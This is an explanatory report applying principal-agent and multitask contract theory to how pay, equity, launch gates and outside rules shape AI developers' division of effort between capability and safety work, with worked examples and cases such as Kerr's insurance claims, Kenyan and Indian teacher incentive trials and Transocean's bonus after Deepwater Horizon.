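# How internal rewards and outside rules shape what AI developers optimise

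## Rewards, targets and rules, and what each of them directs

An AI developer, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, is a company that trains general-purpose AI models near the limit of current capability. Its staff make models more capable, turn them into products, test them for dangers and look for ways to make them safer. Time spent on one of these jobs can't be spent on the others. How staff divide their effort depends on pay, targets and promotion inside the company, and on laws, audits and fines from outside. Economists study both sets of influences through contract theory, for which Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström received the 2016 Nobel memorial prize in economics. The theory grew out of cases such as insurance, sharecropping and the pay of company managers, and its terms also apply to AI developers.

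### Principals, agents and the two layers

The theory describes a principal, who wants work done, and an agent, who does the work and knows more about it than the principal can see. Problems arise when their interests differ and the principal cannot watch the agent. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) illustrates this with vehicle insurance. Covering every loss in full encourages drivers to be careless. Full cover would do no harm if drivers took equal care whoever paid, or if the insurer could see each careless act and refuse to cover the resulting loss. Insurers use deductibles because neither is the case. An employer who pays for results does so for the same two reasons.

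A principal-agent relationship can exist at many levels. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' longer background paper on the prize, *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016), lists workers, chief executives and whole firms as possible agents, and employers, boards of directors and regulators as possible principals. Two layers matter for AI safety. In the outer layer, society is the principal, usually acting through a regulator, and the AI developer is the agent. In the inner layer, the developer is the principal and its staff are the agents.

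Better rewards in the inner layer cannot fix a fault in the outer one. Even if an AI developer could see everything its staff did and paid them for exactly the work it wanted, it would get only as much safety work as it wanted. That may be less than the public would choose, because many of the people a dangerous model could hurt are neither the developer's customers nor its shareholders.

The profit motive leads to some investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to other firms, which bear costs when the model is unsafe. Those firms will pay more for a safer model, so the provider has a reason to invest in safety, and competition among the firms generally raises that investment. A regulator can raise it further with audits and fines, which lower profits and may slow adoption, or with subsidies, which it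 has to fund. But the provider's incentive depends on its customers' costs, so harm to anyone else affects its decision only if a law or court makes that harm a cost to the provider or its customers.

Outside rules can also give a company a reason to be safer while its internal rewards still push managers towards other goals. An AI developer whose owners would lose heavily from a disaster may still pay its managers for this year's sales. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which examines compulsory insurance against catastrophic AI risks, judges that managers' incentives at AI developers probably favour short-term revenue growth over long-term safety. If so, a rule that gives the company a reason to be safer will change daily work only once the company also changes what it rewards.

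### Size of pay, incentive strength and choice of measure

Discussions of pay often run together how much a person gets in total, how far the amount moves with results, and which results count. The simplest contract in the theory keeps them apart:

pay = f + k × m

Here f is the fixed part of pay, m is the performance measure, the observed quantity on which the rest of the pay depends, and k is the incentive strength, or how much pay changes when m changes by one unit. The formal model derives the best k from the noise in the measure and the agent's dislike of risk.

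Suppose two researchers each expect to earn $1 million this year. The first earns it all in salary. The second has a salary of $200,000 and gets another $200,000 for each of the four model launches the company plans. In November, before the fourth launch, a colleague finds a fault in the model that would take three months to repair. Both researchers may argue for the repair, but the delay would cost the second $200,000 of this year's pay and the first nothing.

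Each of the following changes alters one property of a researcher's pay. Doubling the first researcher's salary does not change the choice in November, although it may attract different people to the job and makes dismissal more frightening. Raising the second researcher's launch payment to $250,000 and removing the salary keeps expected pay at $1 million but means a delay costs the researcher more. Paying the second researcher $200,000 for each serious fault found before release, with four expected, keeps the original size and strength but reverses the incentive, so the researcher now earns money by finding the November fault.

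The distinction became well known through work on chief executives. *CEO Incentives* (Jensen and Murphy, 2010), a reprint of a 1990 article, reported that chief executives' total pay changed by only about $3 for every $1,000 change in shareholder value. The amount of pay matters less to shareholders than one would expect from the headlines. Median pay for the head of a large American firm was $10 million, according to the World Economic Forum's *How should CEOs be paid?* (2014), or 0.05% of the value of a $20 billion company.

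*Are CEOs Really Paid Like Bureaucrats?* disputed the view that chief executives have weak incentives. It used 15 years of data on the largest American firms, counted changes in the value of the shares and options that chief executives held, and found that pay responded strongly to performance. The disagreement is about what to count, because salary and bonus alone leave out most of the incentive for anyone whose shares are worth many times their annual salary.

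Incentive strength also affects who takes the job. When a car-glass company switched from fixed pay to pay per piece, output per worker rose by 44%. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that about half of the rise came from the average worker producing more, and the other half from more productive people choosing to work there. An AI developer that paid staff per launch might likewise attract people who like launching products.

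### The instruments

A salary is the fixed part of pay. It does not change with the month's results, so it leaves staff free to divide their time as they judge best, but it gives anyone inclined to coast no extra incentive to work harder.

A bonus is a payment tied to a result over a set period, often a year. Its effect depends almost entirely on the measure used to judge that result.

An equity award is pay in shares, options (the right to buy shares later at a price fixed today) or restricted stock units (a promise of shares once certain conditions are met). Its value follows the company's value, so it rewards whatever investors will pay for. It also rewards luck, because many chief executives' contracts do not adjust for rises in share prices across the whole industry.

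A vesting condition is something that must happen before an equity award belongs to its holder. A common one is that the holder stays at the company for a set period. The Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that the share units of Anthropic's chief executive have a second condition, which is that the registration for the company's stock market listing must take effect.

The prospect of promotion motivates workers even when their current pay doesn't depend on performance. In Holmström's model of careers, other employers take good results today as evidence of ability, and their competing offers raise the worker's future wage. This incentive is strongest early in a career and favours work that outsiders can see.

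A team target pays a group for a joint result. It suits work that can't be divided into individual contributions. Its weakness is free-riding, since each member receives only part of what their extra effort adds.

A launch gate is a condition that a model must meet before release, however good its other results. A bonus formula, by contrast, can let a strong sales figure make up for a poor safety figure. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) compares a gate to the minutes before a rocket launch, when every station answers in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. The paper adds that a power to stop which nobody has used or tested "is a claim, not a fact". In contract theory, a gate allocates a decision right. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences treats such rights as a possible substitute for performance pay where nobody can specify the result in advance or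 verify it afterwards, as in research on new technology.

A legal duty is an outside rule that requires or forbids an act, and a fine is a financial penalty for breaking it. For a company that counts only money, the expected cost of a fine is its amount multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A one-in-ten chance of a $10 million fine has an expected cost of $1 million, which the company can compare with the profit from an early launch.

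### Who does what at an AI developer

AI developers are organised differently, but they need broadly the same kinds of work. In November 2025, Anthropic had separate people leading product, engineering, science and alignment (the effort to make models act as people intend), according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). The table shows the main roles and what would happen if everyone in them received the same bonus for each launch.

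| Role | Work | What a bonus for each launch would encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | Trains models and makes them more able | Faster training runs, and less time on faults that will not show at launch |
| Product | Turns models into services and sells them | Earlier dates and more features |
| Safety research | Develops methods for making models behave as intended | Fixes for the next model, ahead of questions that take years |
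| Risk evaluation | Tests a model for dangerous abilities and behaviour | A verdict that lets the launch go ahead |
| Executives | Set dates and budgets and decide on releases | Shorter tests, wherever testing holds up a release |
| Board | Appoints and oversees the executives | Approval of the executives' plans |

The risk evaluator is in the most awkward position, because the reward depends on the evaluator's own verdict. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, describes a court system with the same defect. In Broward County, Florida, psychiatrists who examined elderly or disabled people for the court earned $325 for finding a person incapacitated and $125 for finding the person competent. Of 598 cases completed in 1993, 570 ended in a finding of incapacity. Kerr offers no comparison with a county that paid a flat fee. Perhaps most of those people really were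 incapacitated, but the verdicts cannot establish this because the psychiatrists earned more for finding incapacity. For AI developers, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that someone challenge each important decision before the company takes it, and that this person's pay and promotion must not depend on the decision going through.

Equity awards influence people in different roles just as unevenly. A researcher with $2 million in shares whose work raises the company's value by one part in ten thousand gains $200, which is little incentive to work harder. An evaluator with the same shares, whose report could delay a major release and reduce the company's value by 3%, stands to lose $60,000. The same award can therefore have a much stronger effect on the few people able to delay a launch than on ordinary researchers. The effect is strongest on executives, who hold more shares and make more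 of the decisions that move the price.

The two layers meet at the board, which oversees the executives on the shareholders' behalf but may also be legally required to consider other people. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. A trust whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic elects and can remove a majority of the directors, but it cannot itself dismiss the chief executive. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board also has a safety and risk committee, which had two members at the time of the company's 2026 listing documents.

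Removing the financial incentive from one position leaves open who can overrule it. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the documents as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

### What it means to say that a company optimises something

Sociologists who study organisations separate official goals from operative ones. Official goals appear in charters, annual reports and public statements. OpenStax's *17.4 Goals or Outcome Statements*, a chapter of a management textbook, describes them as usually ambiguous and aimed at winning acceptance. Operative goals are the ones an organisation pursues through the policies it has in force. They win less acceptance because, as Kerr points out, they specify where the money will come from and which other goals will be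 neglected.

An organisation's policies can diverge from its official goals without any announcement. Encyclopedia.com's article on organizational goals describes sociologist Charles Perrow's study of a general hospital whose official goals changed only gradually while its policies changed sharply. The hospital moved from serving poor Jewish patients towards serving middle-class patients of any faith, and from teaching towards research.

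A company optimises X if its decisions track X when its goals conflict, whatever it states as its goal. A launch that is both safe and profitable fits either goal, so it isn't evidence for either. Postponing a profitable launch to finish safety tests, or launching first and finishing the tests later, is some evidence of what the company optimises, and a series of such decisions is stronger evidence. The pattern can arise without anyone intending it. If bonuses and promotions depend on release dates, decisions can come to track release dates even though no executive chose that as the aim.

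Anthropic warns prospective investors that its corporate structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The warning states an official goal in a document with legal weight. Thezvi, who read the same document, thinks the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and notes that it will not slow the pace of development on its own. Both sources interpret what the document says, but what Anthropic optimises, in the sense used here, depends on what it does when a safety measure would reduce its revenue or weaken its position in the race.

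When rewards conflict with stated goals, bad design is the charitable explanation and often the right one. Kerr lists another possibility, which he calls hypocrisy. The rewarder may be getting the behaviour it wants while claiming not to want it.

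## The multitask problem

Kerr's essay on rewarding A while hoping for B, first published in 1975, consists mostly of cases. In one, an American insurance company wanted staff in its health claims division to pay surgical claims accurately, and it measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid customers complained but overpaid customers usually kept quiet, so new staff soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" Doctors face a similar imbalance, because they risk a lawsuit if they tell a sick patient that nothing is wrong but earn a fee if they treat a healthy one. Kerr therefore expects too much treatment rather than too little.

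Kerr also compares what managers commonly hope for with what they reward. They hope for commitment to quality but reward shipping on schedule, even with defects. They hope to hear bad news early but reward people who bring good news or agree with the boss. Either example could describe an AI developer with a release date to meet. Kerr attributes the mismatch to managers' preference for simple numbers and to some parts of a job being easier to see than others. A professor's publications are easier to count than good teaching, and other universities will pay for a publication record.

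Kerr chose these anecdotes because the rewards had gone wrong, so they don't show how often that happens. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can then be sensible. A university, for example, wants both research and teaching. Whether its reward for publications is a mistake depends on how strong the reward is and how much teaching it displaces, and Kerr's essay gives no way to calculate either.

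### Pay when two tasks compete

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) supplied the calculation in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Their model uses the pay formula from the previous section, f + k × m, where f is the fixed part, m the performance measure and k the incentive strength. The agent chooses how much effort to put into a task, at a private cost C that rises faster as effort grows. The effort brings the principal a benefit B, which need not be observable. The principal observes m, which equals effort plus random noise with variance σ².

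The agent dislikes risk. Pay that depends on a noisy measure is worth less to the agent than a certain sum with the same average, and the difference is ½ × r × k² × σ², where r stands for the strength of the dislike. The principal and agent together therefore gain:

joint gain = B − C − ½ × r × k² × σ²

The fixed part f does not appear, because it only divides the gain between them. Incentive strength decides how much there is to divide. With a single task, the best k is:

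k = B′ / (1 + r × C″ × σ²)

B′ is the benefit from one more unit of effort, and C″ is the rate at which each further unit becomes more costly to the agent. If the measure has no noise, the agent should receive the full benefit of the extra effort. If r, C″ and σ² all equal 1, the agent should receive half of it.

Now add a second task that the principal values and cannot measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom use the example of a teacher whose pupils take tests in basic skills, while nobody tests whether they can think for themselves. The best reward on the tested task becomes:

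k = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r × σ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits from one more unit of effort on the tested and untested tasks. C₁₁ and C₂₂ correspond to C″ for each task. C₁₂ describes how the tasks interact, and is positive if spending an extra hour on one makes it harder for the teacher to spare an hour for the other. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of untested teaching the teacher gives up for each extra unit of tested teaching. So the top line of the formula is the value of the extra tested work minus the value of the work it displaces. The more valuable the displaced work, the weaker the reward should be, even if the test is perfectly accurate.

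A principal can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by reducing the reward for whatever competes with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that if the principal cannot measure the task at all, the only option is to reduce the reward for competing tasks.

The model assumes that pay rises in a straight line with the measure. This suits commission or piecework over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, but it fits less well for research whose results take several years to appear. If noise weakens incentives, companies should also tie pay less closely to performance where results are more uncertain, but *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) questions whether the evidence supports this. Even if that part of the theory is wrong, the result about competing tasks holds, because displaced work has the same value whether or not the agent minds risk.

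### When plain salary is best

In one version of the model, the best incentive strength is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a builder who remodels a house. Finishing on time is easy to measure, but courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice are not, and without them the job is worth nothing to the homeowner. The builder enjoys working up to a point and doesn't mind how the hours are split between the two kinds of work.

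On a fixed fee, the builder works up to that point and is willing to divide the time as the homeowner asks. If the homeowner adds any bonus for finishing on time, however small, only hours spent on speed earn extra money, so the builder spends every hour on speed and the job loses all its value. This holds even if the builder is indifferent to risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why contracts for home remodelling seldom reward timely completion, although delays are common and such clauses are easy to write. Commercial builders work to more standard designs, so their customers can check quality and safely reward speed as well. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge a rival explanation, which is that homeowners often change the design halfway through, and the change would cancel the clause.

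The result depends on people doing useful work without a bonus. Kerr accepts that some will, but calls an employer who relies on it "only a fortunate bystander". An employer who pays the builder a salary relies on more than luck, because the employer can still direct the work. The argument for paying AI developers a plain salary is likewise strongest when they already care about both the model's ability and its safety.

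### A worked example

Suppose an employee of an AI developer divides effort between capability work, e₁, and safety work, e₂. The company can measure only e₁ and pays a bonus of b for each unit. The employee also finds each kind of work worth doing for its own sake, with an intrinsic reward of 1 per unit, and chooses e₁ and e₂ to maximise:

(1 + b)e₁ + e₂ − ½e₁² − ½e₂² − ½e₁e₂

The two squared terms make each task more tiring as the employee does more of it. The last term makes each task more tiring as the employee does more of the other. The employee adds capability work until the strain of one more unit equals its reward, which happens when 1 + b = e₁ + ½e₂. For safety work, the condition is 1 = e₂ + ½e₁. Solving the two equations gives e₁ = (2 + 4b)/3 and e₂ = (2 − 2b)/3.

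Let the company's benefit be e₁ + 3e₂, so a unit of safety work is worth three units of capability work. The last column gives the salary that keeps total pay at 3.

| Bonus b | Capability effort | Safety effort | Company's benefit | Bonus paid | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.33 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

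Total pay is the same in every row, but the company loses a quarter of its benefit between the first row and the last. The loss would be easy to miss because total effort rises from 1.33 to 2 and the only output the company measures triples.

Each extra unit of capability work displaces half a unit of safety work, so the company gains 1 and loses 1.5. With no noise, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula gives a best bonus of 1 − 3 × ½, or −0.5, which means charging the employee for capability work. In practice a charge could backfire, since employees can often make their measured results look worse without losing anything themselves. If negative bonuses are ruled out, the best contract is a plain salary.

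This result depends on giving safety work a weight of 3. The bonus reduces the benefit only if a unit of safety work is worth more than two units of capability work. If the company ignores harm to outsiders and therefore values the two equally, its own benefit rises from 1.33 to 2 as the bonus goes from 0 to 1. A public that gives safety work a weight of 3 still loses.

If the company could measure safety work too, a bonus of 0.5 on both tasks would raise effort on each from 0.67 to 1 and the benefit to 4. Strong incentives do no damage in this example when they cover both tasks. Safety work is hard to measure, partly because nobody can count the accidents it prevents.

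### Precise measures that point the wrong way

George Baker showed in a 1992 article that a performance measure with no noise can still reward the wrong actions, so making the measure in a bonus scheme more accurate may not improve the scheme. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, distinguishes two properties of performance measures. Risk is the random variation in the measure, and distortion is the degree to which it rewards actions out of proportion to the value they create. He applies the framework to research laboratories and nonprofit organisations, among others.

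A simpler example separates the two properties. It keeps the company's benefit at e₁ + 3e₂ but removes the intrinsic rewards and the competition between tasks, so the cost of effort is only ½e₁² + ½e₂². If the company could dictate both efforts, it would choose 1 unit of capability work and 3 of safety work, for a joint gain of 5. The table compares three measures, each at its best incentive strength.

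| What the measure counts | Noise (r × σ²) | Best k | Efforts (e₁, e₂) | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability only | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| Both tasks equally | 0 | 2 | (2, 2) | 4 |
| Safety at three times capability | 10 | 0.5 | (0.5, 1.5) | 2.5 |

The exact measure of capability produces a tenth of the possible gain. A very noisy measure with the right weights produces five times as much. If each measure and the company's benefit are drawn as arrows, with capability along one axis and safety along the other, the loss from distortion depends on the angle between the measure's arrow and the benefit's arrow. Without noise, the share of the possible gain that a measure produces is the squared cosine of that angle. The angle is about 72 degrees for the capability measure and 27 degrees for the measure that counts both tasks equally.

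An AI developer that runs a capability test a thousand times instead of ten reduces the noise in the result, but basing pay on that result would distort effort just as much. A rough judgement of a model's safety could be a better basis for pay, provided its errors are random and not always in the same direction.

### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and other neighbours

Several other problems appear when an organisation ties rewards to a number. Suppose an AI developer pays a team according to how rarely a model gives harmful answers to a fixed set of test questions.

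In the multitask problem, a developer's team really does improve the answers that a test scores, but it spends less time on dangers outside the test. The score still accurately measures what the test covers.

Goodhart's law comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government uses it for control. Before the bonus, models with good scores may well have been safer in general, because the same careful training produced both. Once the team trains the model on similar questions, the score can improve while general safety doesn't, which breaks the correlation.

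The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a related observation in the 1970s about social statistics such as school test scores and police clear-up rates. The more a statistic counts in decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. Campbell's law covers damage to the institution as well as to the statistic. In the example, managers might choose easier questions or move a strict tester to other work.

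Fraud means faking the result. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave pupils the answers to a statewide test to raise her own performance rating. A better-known case is that of staff at the bank Wells Fargo, who opened accounts that customers had not requested. Audits and dismissals can deter faking, but they do not stop an employee from honestly doing the work that is rewarded and neglecting the rest.

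A bonus can also reduce intrinsic motivation directly, which economists call crowding out. In the worked example, the intrinsic reward for safety work stayed at 1 whatever the bonus, and safety effort fell only because capability work replaced it. If a bonus of 0.5 also made safety work feel less worthwhile, lowering its intrinsic reward to 0.8, safety effort would fall to 0.07 instead of 0.33.

*A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a likely case of an incentive changing how people see an obligation. Six of ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, began to fine parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. If a capability bonus at an AI developer had reduced safety effort only by drawing staff time away from it, the developer could expect that effort to recover once it cancelled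 the bonus. If the bonus had also changed how staff saw their work, cancelling it might not be enough.

### If safety and capability work help each other

AI developers have an answer to much of this argument. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) called discussing safety and capability separately a false dichotomy, and said the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. If work on one makes the other easier, rewarding capability would also improve safety.

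If the last term of the employee's calculation is +½e₁e₂ instead of −½e₁e₂, each task makes the other less tiring. A bonus of 1 then raises capability effort from 2 to 3.33, safety effort from 2 to 2.67, and the company's benefit from 8 to 11.33.

But the help has to come from one task making the other easier for the person who does the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best reward is not affected in this way when the tasks complement each other only in the product. Safety work may well be worth more on a capable model, since more people use it and it can do more damage. We can represent this by adding e₁ × e₂ to the company's benefit in the original example, where the tasks compete for effort. As the bonus goes from 0 to 0.5 to 1, the benefit still falls, from 3.11 to 2.78 to 2.00, because the employee has no more time than before and the bonus still directs that time to capability.

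Safety and capability go together in some tasks but not in others. A researcher who uses a strong model to write safety tests gets more done per hour, and training a model to follow instructions can make it both more useful and less harmful. But an evaluator who needs three more weeks of testing before a launch is competing with the product team for that time. A capability bonus is most likely to do harm in tasks like this, which may be a small part of the work a developer calls safety.

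### Splitting the work between people

An employer can also keep tasks from competing for one worker's time by assigning them to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom study an employer who divides many small tasks between two identical workers. The best arrangement gives each task to only one worker, because making a second worker responsible for it would expose both to the same risk without increasing output. It also groups the easily measured tasks into one job with strong incentives and the rest into another with weaker incentives. The worker in the first job works somewhat harder than the other.

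With one employee on capability and another on safety, a bonus of 1 would raise capability effort from 1 to 2 and leave safety effort at 1. This partly supports having separate safety teams on salaries that do not depend on launches. But the model assumes that the employer can group tasks freely, and Holmstrom and Milgrom say that it exaggerates this freedom. The same person is often responsible for both output and quality. For example, the engineer who trains an AI model also decides which odd results to look into, and the employer cannot reassign that decision to another department.

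Separate teams still share computing power, money and calendar time, and someone has to divide these between them. If that person's bonus depends on launches, the multitask problem has moved to a more senior employee, who has more influence over the outcome.

Corts (2007) argues for teams. A company that gives each worker sole charge of some customers, and judges that worker by sales alone, has one measure for two tasks, selling and looking after the customer. It cannot use that measure to change the balance between them. Teams give the manager a richer set of measures. They also expose each worker to colleagues' mistakes, which is a drawback if workers dislike risk and are unsure how able or motivated their colleagues are. Corts makes different assumptions from Holmstrom and Milgrom about which measures the employer has, and each conclusion could be right for a different company.

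Rules about what staff may do are another substitute for pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom predict that an employer will allow a salesperson on commission more personal business in working hours than an official on a fixed salary, because commission gives the salesperson a reason to return to work that the official lacks. They see bureaucracies' rigid rules as a reasonable response to work that is hard to measure. By the same logic, a developer that forbids staff to start on the next model before they finish testing the last one makes safety work easier to choose without having to measure it.

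### Leaving it to a supervisor

Most companies do not pay staff in complicated jobs by formula. Prendergast (1999) derives this from the theory that explicit pay for performance should be absent where people have many opportunities to move effort between tasks. Companies can rely on a supervisor's judgement instead, and Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, treats such subjective assessment as one of the new foundations of incentive theory in the 1990s. A supervisor can credit staff for finding a fault that nobody had thought to look for, and can avoid announcing in advance exactly what will count, which makes it risky to neglect any part of the job. Staff who dislike risk will want more pay in return for this uncertainty.

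A supervisor's judgement also has weaknesses. A court cannot easily check it, so staff have to trust the supervisor to be fair. Staff also gain from spending time pleasing the supervisor, and a supervisor whose own bonus depends on a launch date may not welcome a long list of faults.

Rewards based on judgement can also be too small to matter. In the insurance company that Kerr describes, supervisors could award a rise of 5% to at most two outstanding people in a section, 4% to nearly everyone else, and 3% to those guilty of gross negligence. But anyone absent or late three times in six months lost the whole rise. Staff had a much stronger reason to turn up on time than to work for the extra 1%, so the company got attendance. An AI developer could repeat this by asking managers to consider safety in a rating that changes pay by 1%, while the value of everyone's shares depends on the next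 release.

### What field tests have found

Holmstrom and Milgrom compare their theory with data on how American companies organise sales. Some electronic components companies employ their own sales staff in one district and use independent representatives in another. Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein found that the best predictor of a company using its own staff was how hard it was to measure each person's sales. In fast-food chains, a franchise holder, who owns the restaurant and cares about its future value, keeps at least 90% of sales revenue, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit incentive on sales or profit. These patterns agree with the theory, but the companies chose their own arrangements and may have had other reasons for them.

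Randomised trials give stronger evidence, and two of the best known took place in schools. *Teacher Incentives* (2010), by Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer, reports on a trial in 100 Kenyan primary schools. In half of them, chosen at random, teachers could win prizes worth between 21% and 43% of a month's salary if pupils did well in district exams. Scores rose on the exams linked to the prizes but not on other exams. Teachers held more exam preparation sessions, but they were absent as often as before and set no more homework.

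In *Teacher Performance Pay* (2011), Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman found little sign of diversion in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Teachers in 200 schools could earn bonuses, averaging about 3% of annual pay, for improving pupils' scores in mathematics and language. After two years, their pupils were ahead of those in 100 comparison schools by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. (A standard deviation measures the spread of scores among pupils.) They were also ahead by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies, for which teachers earned no bonus.

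This difference is roughly what the theory predicts. Children who read and calculate better find other subjects easier, so in India the rewarded and unrewarded work probably helped each other. The Indian tests also included questions that required understanding as well as memory, and outsiders administered them, so there was less to gain from narrow preparation. However, both trials could detect neglect only in what was tested. A pupil who learns no science will do badly in a science exam within two years, but an AI developer that neglects a rare, severe danger may see no bad result for much longer. The Indian finding is therefore less reassuring for AI safety than for schools.

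## Why safety outcomes are hard to measure

In this report, an outcome is measurable to the extent that an observer can infer from it how much care someone took. If a result is four times as likely when a company is careful as when it is careless, anyone who sees it should multiply the odds that the company was careful by four. If the result is equally likely either way, it provides no information about care, however precisely someone records it. Holmström showed in 1979 that an employer gains from tying pay to an extra observation only if the observation adds information about what the employee did.

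Serious AI accidents are a poor measure of safety because they are rare, can happen years after the decisions that caused them, and result from many people's actions. When precautions succeed, there is no event to observe.

### What a clean record is worth

A careful AI developer might have a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, and a careless one a 2% chance. The probability of five years without an accident is then 0.99⁵, or 0.951, for the careful developer and 0.98⁵, or 0.904, for the careless one. Five accident-free years are therefore only 1.05 times as likely for the careful developer as for the careless one. The last column of the table shows what an observer should believe after starting with no idea which developer is which.

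| Clean years | Probability if careful | Probability if careless | Factor in favour of care | Chance that the company is careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.951 | 0.904 | 1.05 | 51% |
| 20 | 0.818 | 0.668 | 1.23 | 55% |
| 50 | 0.605 | 0.364 | 1.66 | 62% |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.133 | 2.76 | 73% |

A developer would need 69 years without a safety incident to double the odds that it is safe. No AI developer is that old, and the early part of any record covers models the company has since replaced.

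An accident is more informative, because it is twice as likely at the careless company as at the careful one. But if half of all companies are careful, a third of the accidents will still happen at careful ones. If boards dismissed the head of safety after every accident, they would often dismiss someone whose company had been careful.

When accidents are rare, a bonus for avoiding them gives a manager only a weak incentive to reduce the risk further. A manager who earns $1 million for each accident-free year gains $10,000 on average by cutting the yearly risk from 2% to 1%. If the precautions would reduce the manager's sales commission by more than that, the manager earns more on average by skipping them, and will still collect the safety bonus in about 98 years out of 100.

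A developer can collect trials much faster by running tests than by waiting for time to pass. Suppose a model passes 300 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The developer can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but cannot say how far below. This is an example of the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, at about 3/n after n trials without a failure.

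If a model carries out a million tasks a day, a failure rate of 1% means 10,000 failures daily. Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to one in a million would take three million tests without a failure. The tests also have to be independent. If a developer writes ten scenarios and rewords each of them 30 times, the 300 results may provide little more evidence than ten tests would, and ten tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%.

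### Late harm, shared blame and non-events

Bonuses usually follow the calendar year, but a fault can take longer to appear. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed, during limited internal use, in ways the company's pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI found these failures before releasing the model widely, and paused access to it. If a fault instead takes four years to surface and a quarter of the staff leave each year, fewer than a third of the people who released the model will still be at the company to be held responsible.

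Blame is hard to divide even after a highly visible disaster. In April 2010 the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. The drilling contractor Transocean ran the rig, and BP operated the well. Sixteen months later, Transocean (2011) told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that responsibility was still for the courts to decide, and that its own investigation report was not intended to assign fault.

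An AI accident could have many contributors. Suppose a criminal who wants help from a model has to get past its training, a filter on requests, a monitor and the customer's own checks. If each safeguard misses one attempt in ten, and they fail independently, one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. If the team in charge of the filter then gets careless and the filter's miss rate doubles, two attempts in 10,000 succeed. The developer is unlikely to detect that change from the record of successful attacks for a long time, let alone identify which team caused it.

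When no incident occurs, the safeguards may have worked, the company may have been careless but lucky, or the danger may never have been real. A salesperson can produce a signed contract, but a safety researcher who blocks an attack before anyone tries it has no comparable evidence. Managers who doubt the value of safety work can cite years without incidents as a reason to cut it.

### Incident counts and Transocean's bonus

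Companies can't pay for care directly because nobody can observe it, so they use proxies, which are performance measures that stand in for it. The simplest proxy is a count of what went wrong. Safety made up 25% of Transocean's 2010 executive bonus plan, split equally between an injury rate and a severity rate.

The injury rate is the number of deaths, and of injuries or illnesses that need more than minor first aid, per 200,000 hours worked, which is roughly a year's work for 100 people. A death adds one to the count, the same as a cut that needs stitches. In a company whose staff work 40 million hours a year, nine deaths would raise the rate by 0.045, compared with Transocean's target of 0.73 for the year.

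The severity rate scores each incident by how badly it could have ended, from 1 for minor first aid to 30 for a death. The scale has no higher value for an accident that could kill everyone on board. The managers responsible for the rig fill in the report that determines the score, although the company reviews their work.

In the year of the explosion, Transocean's injury rate was 0.74, which narrowly missed its target, but the company beat its target for the severity rate. The formula awarded executives 115% of their target bonus for safety. The company told shareholders that, by these two measures, it had achieved "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". Barr (2011), in *Bonuses come first at Transocean*, wrote that the statistics ignored the 11 deaths. Transocean's injury rate does count deaths, but it gives them no more weight than other injuries.

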